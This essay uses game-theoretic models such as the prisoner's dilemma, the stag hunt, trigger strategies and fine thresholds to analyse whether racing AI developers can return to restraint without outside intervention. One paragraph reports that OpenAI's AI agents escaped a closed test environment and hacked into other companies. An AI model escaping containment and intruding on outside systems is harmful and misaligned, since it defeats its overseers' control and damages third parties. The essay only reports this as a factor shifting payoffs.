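# Reversing entrenched defection: outside intervention in cooperative games and in the race between AI developers

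## What it means for defection to be locked in

Two companies are building ever more capable AI models. Each would rather both slowed down, so that safety work could keep up, than both continued at full speed. Neither slows down, because a company that did so alone would lose customers and investors to the other. This trap is an example of the prisoner's dilemma, a model from 1950 in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Many people conclude from the model that rivals in this trap cannot get out by themselves and that an outsider, usually a government, has to step in. Part of that conclusion follows from how game theorists define the dilemma, but the rest is a claim about the world that could be wrong.

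The leading AI developers now describe their position in similar terms. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to make a slowdown possible. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), AI may be safer if everyone slows together, but whoever slows alone risks defeat. In September the head of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote, "We must slow the pace" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Within nine hours, the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. In theory any of them could slow down at any time, but competition stands in the way, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported.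 The companies' proposals therefore rely on mutual action and to some extent on government.

### One matrix

Call the two companies A and B, and suppose for now that each chooses once, without knowing what the other will do. To *cooperate* is to hold back for the common good, which here means pacing development to a rate that safety work can match. To *defect* is to press ahead for private gain, or race. A company gets T, the "temptation", if it races while the other holds back, and R, the "reward", if both hold back. It gets P, the "punishment", if both race, and S, the "sucker" payoff, if it alone holds back. The letters are standard, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by their order: T > R > P > S. Let T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. Then the outcomes are these, with A's payoff first:

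| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Defecting gives A 1 more in the first column and 2 more in the second. A choice that gives a player more whatever the others do is a *dominant strategy*. Defection is dominant for A, and for B too, since B faces the same payoffs.

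An *equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. If both companies cooperate, either can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting. If only one defects, the other can raise its payoff from 0 to 2 by defecting too. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, because a company that stopped defecting alone would drop from 2 to 0. It gives each company 2, although both would get 3 if they cooperated.

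A would do better by racing even if it were certain that B would hold back. A therefore has a reason to race without distrusting B or even knowing B's payoffs, and in this game an honest exchange of good intentions does not change the outcome.

### Three ways of being stuck

In a 1968 essay on the "tragedy of the commons", the ecologist Garrett Hardin described a herdsman on an open pasture who keeps the whole income from each extra cow but bears only a share of the damage. The herdsman is therefore "locked into a system that compels him to increase his herd". Many policy analysts took from Hardin the lesson that outside authorities must impose rules. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Ostrom (1990) objected that much of their work presumed that every collective action problem is a prisoner's dilemma. The objection matters because a small change in the payoffs produces a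 different game in which the same players race just as hard.

Here, *lock-in* means a state of mutual defection in which no player can gain by being the only one to stop defecting. All three games below have such a state. Swapping T and R in the running matrix gives the second game, and swapping R and P instead gives the third.

| Game | T | R | P | S | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Mutual defection only |
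| Stag hunt | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Mutual cooperation; mutual defection |
| Deadlock | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | Mutual defection only |

The *stag hunt* takes its name from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can bring down a stag together or each catch a hare alone. Mutual defection holds here because a company that cooperates alone still drops from 2 to 0. But mutual cooperation would hold as well, since a company that broke away from it would drop from 4 to 3. The players keep racing because of what they expect of each other. Suppose A thinks B will cooperate with probability p. Cooperating is then worth 4p to A, and defecting is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, so A should cooperate if p exceeds two thirds. (In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives a threshold of 2, so no amount of trust is enough.) Two thirds is a high threshold, and it is harder to reach with more players. If a single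 defector spoils the result for everyone, and each of four rivals is independently 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all four do is about 66%, just short of what A needs.

In *deadlock* the players race because they prefer racing. Defection is dominant, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but mutual defection gives each player 3 and mutual cooperation only 2, so neither would gain from a move to mutual cooperation. An outsider might still want to force restraint on the two companies for the sake of everybody else, and might be right to, but would be regulating them against their wishes. Dasdan (2025) raises this possibility for AI in *The Tragedy of Productivity*: a developer that expects to win the race may prefer it to an outcome in which it has to share the gains. Dasdan replies that a catastrophe would reach the winner too, and that nobody knows in advance who the winner will be, but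 concedes that this reply works only if developers take such risks into account when they decide. Public calls for a slowdown are weak evidence that they do, because a company in deadlock would lose almost nothing by making one.

The two-company picture can mislead, because real rivals need not all be in the same position. Suppose A's temptation falls from 4 to 2 while B's payoffs stay the same. A would now hold back if B did, but B still races whatever A does. A expects this and races too. Mutual defection is again the only equilibrium, although defection is dominant only for B. Dasdan proves with a similar example that this can happen whenever the players are unequal. If the players are identical, universal defection can be a unique and jointly worse equilibrium only if defection is dominant for all of them. I think the unequal case is rather encouraging for anyone designing a remedy, because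 changing B's payoffs alone would be enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium.

Nobody can tell these situations apart by watching companies race, and the boundaries between them can move. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) models AI researchers who decide whether to follow an ethical norm. A researcher who follows it gives up a fraction c of what they have. If too few in a group follow it, everyone in the group loses a fraction m with probability r. The researcher whose contribution tips the group over the threshold benefits from following the norm when r × m is greater than c. Anyone else only loses by following it. Groups form at random, and researchers copy whoever is doing better. For some values of group size, c and perceived risk, universal defection is the only stable state. For others, there is a second stable state in which some researchers follow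 the norm. Small groups, a small c and a high perceived risk of failure all favour cooperation. The simulations use invented numbers, but they show that one set of rules can produce two kinds of lock-in.

### The claim, and what a single play proves

The claim under test is that once defection is dominant for rivals who would all gain from restraint, cooperation can return only through outside intervention. An outside, or *exogenous*, intervention here means a change to the game made by someone who is not a player in it as modelled.

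For a single play, the claim is close to true by definition. Mutual cooperation cannot be an equilibrium while T is greater than R, so anything that makes it one must turn the game into a different game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics such as Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore go further, arguing that a true prisoner's dilemma is a poor model of the problem of cooperation because it would make the problem unsolvable. Some philosophers dissent in the case where B is an exact replica of A. Because the two will choose alike, they conclude that A should cooperate and collect 3 instead of 2. Others answer that A's choice does not cause B's, so A still does better by defecting.

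But the definition establishes only that the game has to change, not who has to change it or whether it was a single play to begin with. Earlier versions of Dasdan's paper included persistence among the conclusions of its main theorem. Dasdan withdrew that conclusion in the November 2026 version because the theorem covers one play and does not show that mutual defection resists intervention.

Repeating the game is the most familiar way to escape mutual defection. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the game at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in 1950, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. John Nash pointed out in response that a long series of plays is a different game, in which a player can punish a defection in a later round.

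Payoffs can also shift without anyone intervening. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios. A temporary pause is much less than leaving the race, but an accident of this kind can change what a company expects to gain from racing.

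The word "outside" can also be read broadly or narrowly. If the model treats each company as one player, employees who threaten to resign unless their company slows down count as outside, as do shareholders, insurers and customers. On this broad reading, the claim is nearly always true and barely helps a government decide whether it needs to act. If only a public authority counts as outside, evidence can refute the claim. A contract between A and B is a borderline case, because the companies write it themselves but rely on a court to enforce it.

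### Four things an intervention can change

**Payoffs.** A fine of 3 on any company that defects lowers T from 4 to 1 and P from 2 to −1, which makes cooperation dominant. Subsidies and legal liability can also change the payoffs. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that help AI companies cooperate. Four correspond to the payoffs: large shared gains from cooperation (a high R), little to lose by cooperating alone (an S that is not too low), little to gain by defecting alone (a low T) and large shared losses from mutual defection (a low P). The fifth is trust. In a single play, lowering P may not change either company's choice. If P falls from 2 to 1, mutual racing becomes worse for both companies, but each still prefers 1 to the 0 it would get by holding back alone. If the loss is a catastrophe that affects everyone,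 S falls along with P. Larger shared losses therefore make cooperation more valuable, but they don't necessarily make it more attractive to the company that has to go first.

Amodei has proposed that frontier developers, the companies building the most capable models, give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with office space and company laptops, and Altman has said that OpenAI will do the same. In a stag hunt, such inspection could raise A's confidence in B above two thirds, which might be enough. In a single prisoner's dilemma, inspection alone doesn't help, because A races whatever it learns about B, but it can make fines workable by detecting defection. Information about a company's own risks, however, can change the payoffs as the company sees them.

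**The set of players.** If A and B had one owner who cared about their total payoff, the owner would hold both back, because mutual cooperation yields a total of 6 and every other outcome yields 4. The obvious obstacle is antitrust law. Dasdan, writing about firms that might agree to shorten working hours, notes that a merger that lets firms coordinate on restraint also lets them coordinate on prices. Even if the merger were allowed, a new entrant that races would undo the arrangement.

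An intervention can change which moves are allowed. An effective ban removes the option to defect. An intervention can also add a move, such as letting each company sit out, with a payoff of 2.5 to both if either does. Defection is then no longer dominant, because a company that expects its rival to defect does better by sitting out, and mutual defection stops being an equilibrium. But a company that expects its rival to cooperate still prefers to defect for 4, so the two settle on sitting out rather than cooperating. An intervention can therefore end the dominance of defection without restoring cooperation. A more promising addition is a *conditional commitment*, a promise to hold back that binds only if named others hold back too.

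None of these changes has to come from a government. Askell and colleagues address their suggestions, which include joint research and more openness to oversight, to AI companies as well as to other parties. A government is not always outside the game, either. The signatories of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, write that "each company—and country" is under pressure not to slow down unilaterally. A US law that limited how fast Anthropic and OpenAI could develop AI would be an outside intervention in the game between those two companies, but in a game between the United States and China it would be a cooperative move by the United States, with no assurance that China would cooperate too.

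## When cooperation can return without outside help

With each training run and release, AI developers decide again whether to cooperate, and each eventually learns what the others did. A company can therefore retaliate against a rival's defection in a later round. If fear of retaliation is enough to keep both companies cooperating, they need no outside intervention, and the strong form of the claim is false for them.

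### The trigger condition

Suppose A and B play the running matrix repeatedly, with no fixed last round. The *discount factor*, written δ, is the weight a company gives to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. If δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 points next round is worth 2.7 points now. The discount factor reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next round.

Let both companies follow a *trigger strategy*: hold back at first, keep holding back as long as nobody has raced, and race forever once anybody has. If both keep to it, each gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A company that breaks away gets T once and P in every round after that, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good when

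δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the running matrix, the threshold for δ is (4 − 3)/(4 − 2), or 0.5. At δ = 0.9, a company earns 30 by holding back and 22 by breaking away, so it holds back. At δ = 0.4, it earns 5 by holding back and 5.33 by breaking away, so it breaks away. Above the threshold, the threat of a return to racing sustains cooperation. The threat is credible because mutual racing is an equilibrium of the single game, so once both companies race, neither gains by being the only one to stop.

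This is a simple case of the *folk theorem*, so called because game theorists knew the result before anyone published it. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022) gives the standard version for players who see every action. If the players are patient enough and a technical condition holds, some equilibrium yields any given average payoffs that the game can produce, provided each player gets more than the minimum the others could hold that player to. In the running matrix that minimum is 2, because a company that always races never gets less. Payoffs of 3 each therefore qualify. So does a lopsided deal in which A always holds back and B races every tenth round, which gives A an average of 2.7 and B 3.1.

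Repetition makes recovery possible, but two companies that are already racing can go on racing forever, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are. If A expects B to race in every round whatever A does, holding back lowers A's payoff by 2 each round and brings no later gain.

People in laboratory experiments often cooperate without outside help. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 experimental papers on the prisoner's dilemma, with 2,415 participants. In the repeated games, a random draw with known odds decided after each round whether the pair would play another. In the first round of their seventh game, 49% of participants cooperated when cooperation could be an equilibrium, and 14% did when it could not. As theory predicts, cooperation was more common where it could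 last, but about half the participants still defected in those games.

One reason is the fear of being the only cooperator. S does not appear in the trigger condition, but it matters to a player who is unsure what the other will do. Economists call a strategy *risk dominant* if it is the better choice against an opponent who is equally likely to pick either of two strategies. For the trigger strategy to be risk dominant over permanent defection in the running matrix, δ must be at least 0.75. By the fifteenth game, 63% of participants cooperated where cooperation was risk dominant and 20% where it was not. Many participants could still defect even when cooperation was risk dominant. In two experiments with the same 0.875 chance of another round, 86% cooperated in one and about a third in the other, where players lost roughly ten times as much by cooperating alone.

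The chance of another round also had a larger effect on people who had practiced. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that increasing that chance from about 0.1 to 0.9 raises cooperation from 20% to 81% among people in their fifteenth game, but only from 49% to 62% among people in their first. AI companies are unlikely to get that much practice at racing each other.

### How recovery could start from inside

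In 1981 the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton asked how cooperation could start among defectors. They imagined a large population whose members meet in pairs and play repeatedly. A newcomer who plays *tit for tat* cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. A single newcomer of this kind does worse than the defectors around it, but a cluster of them may do better.

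With the running matrix and a 0.9 chance of another round, two defectors earn 20 each from an encounter. A reciprocator earns 18 against a defector, because it loses the first round, and 30 against another reciprocator. If a share p of its encounters are with other reciprocators, it averages 18 + 12p, which is more than 20 once p exceeds one sixth. A cluster of reciprocators can then grow, as others copy whoever is doing well. Defectors cannot invade a population of reciprocators in the same way, because a defector earns 22 from a reciprocator and 20 from another defector, both less than the 30 that reciprocators earn from each other.

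The argument applies only partly to AI companies. It assumes that a company can cooperate with its partners without also cooperating with everyone else. Companies can share findings about accidents this way, and a cluster of two or three could start now. But a company can't slow a training run only in relation to its partners, because it also falls behind rivals outside the cluster.

Players may also begin to cooperate by talking, which can help them settle on the good equilibrium when a repeated game has both a good and a bad one. In *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, Andres (2024) derived a separate critical discount factor for players who can talk before they choose, and found it useful for predicting cooperation in experiments.

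A company can also signal that it is willing to cooperate by holding back for one round while its rival races. In the running matrix, A loses 2 by doing this. If B responds by holding back from the next round on, A gains 1 in every later round, which is worth 9 today at δ = 0.9. The signal is therefore worth sending if A thinks B has at least a 2 in 9 chance of responding.

Any restraint the companies reach also has to survive mistakes. Under the trigger strategy, one misread move ends cooperation for good. Tit for tat is hardly better. After one slip, two players who copy each other take turns defecting, so each averages 2 from alternating payoffs of 4 and 0, the same as from racing. A more forgiving rule is for both to race for two rounds after any defection before returning to restraint. At δ = 0.9, a cheat gains 1 at once and loses 1 in each of the next two rounds, a loss worth 1.71 today,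 so cheating still leaves it worse off. One round of punishment would be too short, because the loss would be worth only 0.9. At δ = 0.6 the punishment has to last three rounds, and at δ = 0.5 it has to last forever. Companies that expect a short future therefore can't deter cheating with a forgiving rule, but without one, a false accusation would end all the cooperation they had left.

Chance could also move a group from one equilibrium to the other. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models a population in which the more successful strategy spreads but some players switch at random in every period. When a two-strategy game has two equilibria like those in a stag hunt, the population eventually spends nearly all its time at the risk-dominant one, because leaving it takes more simultaneous random switches than reaching it. Theorists call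 such a state *stochastically stable*.

In a population of 100 players who choose between the trigger strategy and permanent defection, the trigger strategy does better at δ = 0.9 once about a fifth of the others use it. This is slightly more than the one sixth above because defectors now also meet and profit from reciprocators. About 20 simultaneous switches are enough to lead the population out of defection, and it takes about 80 to lead it back. At δ = 0.6 these numbers are reversed, so random switching favours defection even though cooperation is still an equilibrium.

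The wait for cooperation to return by chance can be very long. If each defector has a 5% chance of switching in any round, the chance that 20 or more of the 100 switch together is about one in ten million. Small groups can recover faster. Among five players, a single switch means that each of the other four meets a reciprocator in a quarter of its encounters, which is enough for cooperation to spread. LaCroix and Mohseni included random switching in their simulations of AI researchers and concluded that chance can help make cooperation viable. But the long-run prediction assumes that mistakes are equally likely in both states. If companies are more likely to abandon restraint by mistake than to adopt it by mistake, which seems plausible when investors reward growth, the prediction can reverse.

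### A race with a finish line

These routes all depend on a long future, which a race to build AI so capable that it gives its owner a lasting lead might not have. If each round has a chance h of ending the race, the next round takes place with probability 1 − h, so the effective discount factor is δ(1 − h). With δ = 0.9 and h = 0.5, this is 0.45, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so cooperation fails even though the payoffs have not changed. At δ = 0.9, the trigger strategy works only if h is at most 4/9, and cooperation is risk dominant only if h is at most 1/6.

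A known final round is worse, because nobody would hold back in it, and so nobody would have anything to lose by racing in the round before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People do not follow the logic that far, but Dal Bó and Fréchette describe a collapse of cooperation at the end as a hallmark of games with a known length. A shared belief that the finish is near could therefore set off defection even if it is wrong.

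Reciprocity can work even in a fast race if rivals respond to defection quickly enough. A round here is the time rivals take to notice a defection and respond to it. Suppose the race has an even chance of ending within a year and companies value next year's payoffs at 0.9 of this year's. If they can respond only once a year, the effective discount factor is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. If they can respond every month, the chance of the race ending within a round is only about 6%, so the effective discount factor is about 0.94 and the trigger strategy works easily.

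Late detection makes cooperation harder to sustain. A player who cheats unnoticed for L rounds collects T in each of them, so the condition for cooperation becomes δ^L ≥ 0.5. At δ = 0.9, cooperation survives a delay of at most six rounds. If the race also has a 10% chance of ending each round, the limit falls to three.

A decisive prize increases the temptation to defect. Suppose the race still has a 10% chance of ending each round, so the effective discount factor is 0.81, and that when it ends the winner gains 50 and the loser loses 50. If both companies behave alike, each is equally likely to win, so the expected gain from the prize is zero. If A races alone, it is sure to win if the race ends that round, so the round is worth 4 + 0.1 × 50, or 9. The threshold for cooperation rises to (9 − 3)/(9 − 2), or about 0.86. Cooperation fails because the discount factor is below this threshold.

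This result assumes that the finish is just as likely to arrive while both companies hold back. If only racing can lead to the finish, mutual restraint keeps the discount factor at 0.9 and is worth 30, while breaking away is worth about 17.5 (counting only the prize after the finish). Pacing therefore helps to sustain itself if it postpones the finish, but not if it leaves a third company free to get there first.

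In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) found that rivals can sometimes keep a pact even when the race has a decisive prize. In their model of two states, any new discovery may be the breakthrough that ends the race, bringing the winner a lasting benefit and the loser lasting harm. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both. Under the pact, the state that is behind stops its research, and the leader hands over one older discovery for each new one it makes. If either breaks the deal, both race from then on.

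In one numerical example, both states keep the pact when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the lead is only one, the laggard prefers to race because it might win. If the lead is three or more, the leader prefers to break the pact because it expects to win anyway. Higher stakes can help by giving a leader with a modest lead more reason to fear losing it. But the race in this example is unlikely to end soon, with a 4% chance per round under the pact. The pact also holds back only the laggard, so it makes the race safer by leaving one state racing instead of two, without slowing the leader.

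Having more companies does not by itself raise the threshold. Wolitzky notes that when everyone sees every action, the discount factor players need does not depend on the number of players. But the condition must hold for each company, so the least patient one, or the one with the most to gain from racing, can end the cooperation.

The number of companies matters much more when the evidence is poor. If companies see only a noisy overall signal, such as the general speed of progress in AI, one company's choice barely affects that signal. Wolitzky surveys proofs that, with patience and the amount of information held fixed, incentives to cooperate fade as the population grows. They fade faster if a bad signal leads to the same punishment for everyone, guilty or not. These proofs concern large populations, and there are only a handful of frontier developers, but those developers also need evidence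 of which company raced.

### Where the claim holds and where it fails

Dasdan combines patience, temptation and detection in a single condition. In this model, if one company races while all the others hold back, a public alarm goes off with probability ψ. There are no false alarms and no outside penalties. Everybody holds back until the first alarm and races forever after it. Let G be what a company gains in one round by racing while the others hold back, and v what it gains per round when all hold back instead of all racing. The arrangement is an equilibrium if and only if, for every company,

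(1 − δ)G ≤ δψv.

In the running example's matrix, G and v are both 1, so δ must be at least 1/(1 + ψ). The table applies this threshold to the cases above, starting from δ = 0.9.

| Situation | Discount factor needed | Effective discount factor | Can restraint last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finish line, certain detection | 0.50 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 50% chance per round that the race ends, certain detection | 0.50 | 0.45 | No |
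| 10% chance that it ends, detection half the time | 0.67 | 0.81 | Yes |
| 10% chance that it ends, detection one time in ten | 0.91 | 0.81 | No |
| 10% chance that it ends, certain detection, prize of 50 | 0.86 | 0.81 | No |

Dasdan also proves a stronger result for games in which a company that races can always secure at least P, as it can in the running matrix. If the inequality fails for even one company, no arrangement that relies only on the public alarm and the companies' own responses can keep all of them holding back permanently. The proof does not rule out partial or temporary restraint, and it does not cover false alarms. Nobody has measured δ or ψ for AI developers, but Dasdan hypothesizes that the inequality fails for at least one of them.

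For lasting restraint by every company, the claim is true when the companies face one last decisive choice. It is also true when the inequality fails for any company whose restraint the others need. In that case, something has to change that company's payoffs, the odds of detection or the expected length of the race. The claim is false when the inequality holds for every company, because lasting restraint is then an equilibrium that they can reach by themselves.

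Companies that could sustain restraint may still fail to reach it. In the running matrix, if detection is certain, a discount factor between 0.5 and 0.75 is high enough to sustain restraint but too low to make it risk dominant. Companies in that range could keep racing for years because none wants to hold back first. An outsider could help without fining anyone, by giving each company good reason to expect the others to hold back too, though the companies do not strictly need one.

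## How strong an outside push must be, and whether it can be withdrawn

Some companies cannot sustain restraint on their own, because they discount the future too heavily, rarely detect each other's defections, or face one last decisive choice. An outsider can change their payoffs, most simply with a fine. How large the fine must be depends partly on what the companies are already doing, since ending a race can take a larger fine than preventing one.

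### Two thresholds for one fine

This example uses the running matrix (T = 4, R = 3, P = 2, S = 0) and assumes that each company looks only at the current round and expects the other to repeat its last move. An authority fines any company that races. The expected fine, f, is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A company that races alone now gets 4 − f, and if both race, each gets 2 − f.

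If both companies are holding back, either would gain T − R = 1 by racing, so any expected fine above 1 deters it. If both are racing, a company that stops alone loses P − S = 2, so it stops only if the expected fine is above 2, which makes holding back the dominant strategy. Between 1 and 2, the fine turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which both holding back and both racing are equilibria.

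| Expected fine | If both were racing | If both were holding back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | They keep racing | They start racing |
| 1.5 | They keep racing | They keep holding back |
| 2.5 | They start holding back | They keep holding back |

The middle row is an example of *hysteresis*, which means that restoring a state takes a stronger push than maintaining it. If the authority raises the fine slowly from zero, the companies race until the fine passes 2. If it then lowers the fine, they hold back until the fine drops below 1. Once restraint has returned, the authority can therefore almost halve the fine but not abolish it. It also has reason to leave a margin above 1, because if it cuts the fine to 0.9 by mistake and the race resumes, going back to 1.1 will not end the race.

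A fine of 1.5 would have prevented the race if the authority had introduced it before the race began. Once the race is under way, the same fine changes neither company's behaviour and leaves each with 0.5 instead of 2. The fine is too small, but observers might conclude that these companies do not respond to fines. A fine of 2.1 would cost the companies less, because both would stop racing and neither would pay it.

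The fine must be larger when detection is weak. If the authority catches a racing company with probability q, the fine must exceed 2/q to end a race and 1/q to prevent one. These thresholds are 4 and 2 at q = 0.5, and 20 and 10 at q = 0.1. False accusations raise them further. If the authority also has a probability e of fining a company that held back, only the difference between the two probabilities deters racing, so the fine must exceed 2/(q − e) to end a race. At q = 0.5 and e = 0.1, that is 5 instead of 4.

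A decisive prize can raise the necessary fine above what a company can pay. In the earlier example, a race had a 10% chance of ending in each round, when the winner would gain 50 and the loser would lose 50. Racing alone in a round was worth 9, and holding back alone was worth −5. The expected fine must then exceed 6 to prevent a race and 7 to end one. If the authority catches only one racer in ten, the fine itself must exceed 70 to end the race, which is more than the prize. Since no authority can collect more than a company owns, better detection is the more practical remedy here.

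### Critical mass

Thomas Schelling, in *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), used the physicists' term *critical mass* for the number of people who must take part in an activity before it keeps itself going. The fined game has a critical mass too. Suppose a company expects a share x of its rivals to hold back, and its payoff is the average of its payoffs against each rival. Holding back is worth 3x. Racing is worth 4x + 2(1 − x) − f, or 2 + 2x − f, where f is the expected fine. Holding back is therefore better when x is greater than 2 − f. If the expected fine is 1.5, a company will want to hold back only when it expects more than half of its rivals to do so. If the fine is 1.1, it must expect more than 90% of them to hold back.

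Restraint spreads only above the critical mass, where companies that hold back do better than those that race. Below it, they do worse and give up. An authority that cannot raise the fine above 2 could therefore try to recruit a critical mass instead. For example, if five companies are racing and the expected fine is 1.6, the critical share is 40%. If two of them bind themselves to hold back, each of the other three has half of its four rivals holding back, which is enough to make it follow. The first two then no longer need to be bound, because they get 3 from holding back and would get 2.4 from racing.

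The authority could also concentrate its effort on one company. An expected fine above 2 stops that company whatever the others do. A quarter of the next company's rivals are then holding back, so a fine above 1.75 is enough for it. The remaining three need fines above 1.5, 1.25 and 1. Once all five have stopped, a fine of 1.1 is enough for each of them. The law may not allow different fines for the same conduct, but inspectors could get the same effect by watching one company more closely than the rest.

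These calculations assume that each additional racer does the same damage. If a single racer spoils the result for everyone, the critical mass is the whole group, and recruiting two companies out of five achieves nothing.

Fines can be much smaller if the companies can also retaliate against each other, because the authority only has to add the deterrence that retaliation lacks. Suppose the companies play the trigger strategy, racing forever once anybody has raced, and the authority fines each company in every round it races. In the running matrix, restraint then lasts if the expected fine f is at least 1 − 2δ, where δ is the effective discount factor. If δ is 0.5 or more, no fine is needed. In the race with a 50% chance of ending each round, where δ was 0.45, an expected fine of 0.1 is enough. In the example with the prize of 50, the expected fine must be about 0.33, compared with 6 in a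 single play.

A modest fine also makes it easier for restraint to start in a repeated game. At δ = 0.9 and with no fine, the trigger strategy does better than permanent defection once about a fifth of the population uses it. An expected fine of 1 lowers that share to about one nineteenth. The fine makes permanent racing less attractive, and companies that return to restraint don't pay it.

### Payoffs with no gap, and punishment that creates one

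The gap between the two thresholds is a property of these payoffs, and other prisoner's dilemmas do not have it. In general, the expected fine needed when a share x of rivals hold back is

(T − R)x + (P − S)(1 − x).

If T − R equals P − S, the fine needed to deter defection is the same whatever the others do. A race then ends at the same fine that would have prevented it, and resumes as soon as the fine drops below that level.

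The pattern changes again if T − R is larger than P − S, as when T = 6, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. A company then gains 3 by racing against a rival that holds back, but loses only 1 by holding back against a rival that races. An expected fine of 2 makes each company want to do the opposite of the other, so in a large population about half would race and half would hold back. Restraint would rise gradually as the fine increased and fall just as gradually as it was cut. A small fine therefore gets early results, but the authority can never relax it without losing some restraint.

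The gap is widest when players mainly fear being left behind, and there may be no gap when they mainly want to get ahead of rivals who have stopped.

Punishment by the players can create a gap where the payoffs alone have none. Hintze and Adami (2012), in *Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis*, studied groups of five in which each member can pay one unit into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by a factor r and divides it equally among the members. Each contributor gets back r/5 of the unit they paid in, so without punishment a member gains by contributing only if r is above 5, whatever the others do. Hintze and Adami then let members fine defectors at some cost to themselves. Defectors lose more to fines where contributors are common, and contributors spend more on fining where defectors are common.

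Suppose, in their equations, that every contributor punishes, a defector surrounded by punishers loses 0.8, and a punisher surrounded by defectors loses 0.2. Established cooperation can then survive until r falls to 1, but cooperators cannot take over a population of defectors until r exceeds 6. Peer punishment makes cooperation easier to keep but harder to start. With an outside fine, the players do not have to give up any of their own payoff to punish defectors, and the size of the fine need not depend on how many players already cooperate.

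Hintze and Adami checked this with simulated populations of 1,024 individuals, who inherited their tendencies to contribute and to punish from those who had earned more. They slowly raised r, the return on the common pool, and then lowered it again. The populations showed some hysteresis even without punishment, and much more with it. Cooperation lasted until r fell to about 4.15, but defection persisted well past that point when r was rising. The experiment varied r and not the size of the fine, so it supports the idea of two thresholds but doesn't test their values.

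Once nearly everyone in the simulations contributed, punishers had nobody left to punish, and natural selection stopped favouring the tendency to punish. As punishers became rarer, defectors could return. Similarly, a regulator that has fined nobody for years could lose its budget, even though the companies comply because of the threat of a fine.

Payoffs can also change while people play. In *Contagious cooperation, temptation, and ecosystem collapse*, Richter, van Soest and Grasman modelled a community that harvests a shared resource such as fish. Cooperators win over some of the defectors they meet, but the temptation to defect grows as the resource becomes scarcer. A growing population or better harvesting technology can slowly wear cooperation down until it suddenly collapses. Restoring it is then difficult and costly, if possible at all. In such a system, a government does better to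 step in while most people still cooperate.

### Raising an incentive and taking it away

In *A Change Would Do You Good* (2004), Brandts and Cooper tested whether a temporary incentive can have a lasting effect. In Barcelona and Cleveland, 58 groups of four students played a game resembling a stag hunt. Each student chose to work hard for 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours, at a cost of 5 units an hour. Everyone in the group then received a bonus for each hour of hard work by the member who had done the least.

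With a bonus of 6 an hour, a student who went from 0 to 10 hours paid 50 whatever the others did, and came out only 10 ahead if the other three did the same. Raising effort was worthwhile only if each of the others was at least 94% likely to do so too. After ten rounds, 45 of the 58 groups had at least one student choosing zero hours.

For the next ten rounds, the experimenters raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 in 48 of the groups. Of the 38 stuck at zero before the raise, 15 had all four members at full effort by round 20, while 11 were still at zero. In the groups whose bonus stayed at 6, minimum effort remained flat, so a pause and an announcement alone were not enough.

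The largest raise did no better than the smaller ones, even though it gave a much stronger incentive. With a bonus of 14, joining in was worthwhile even if each of the other members was only about 71% likely to do so. Yet only 7 of the 24 stuck groups reached full effort at that bonus, compared with 8 of the 14 groups with a bonus of 8 or 10. Brandts and Cooper concluded that the raise worked mainly as a signal for everyone to move together. Groups did better when more of their members responded by immediately adding at least 20 hours.

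The experimenters then cut the bonus from 14 back to 6 in ten groups, eight of which had raised their effort above zero. Of those eight, two stayed at full effort until the end, two slipped but recovered, and four settled at a lower level. Average minimum effort fell sharply but stayed above its starting level. In the groups that recovered, the members who had not cut their effort held steady long enough to bring the others back. In other groups, whose bonus was cut only from 14 to 10, effort rose slightly.

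This is good evidence that a temporary push can move people between two equilibria. But with a bonus of 6, full effort was already an equilibrium. No student could gain by slacking while the other three worked, so the students only needed reassurance that the others would work too. In the running matrix, this corresponds to a fine that is already above 1 and can stay there.

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) reports an experiment in which 112 students played in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens a round to keep or put into a common project. A token in the project paid 0.4 to every member of the group, so the contributor lost 0.6 on it however much the others gave. T − R and P − S are therefore equal in this game, and a fine of fixed size would have only one threshold.

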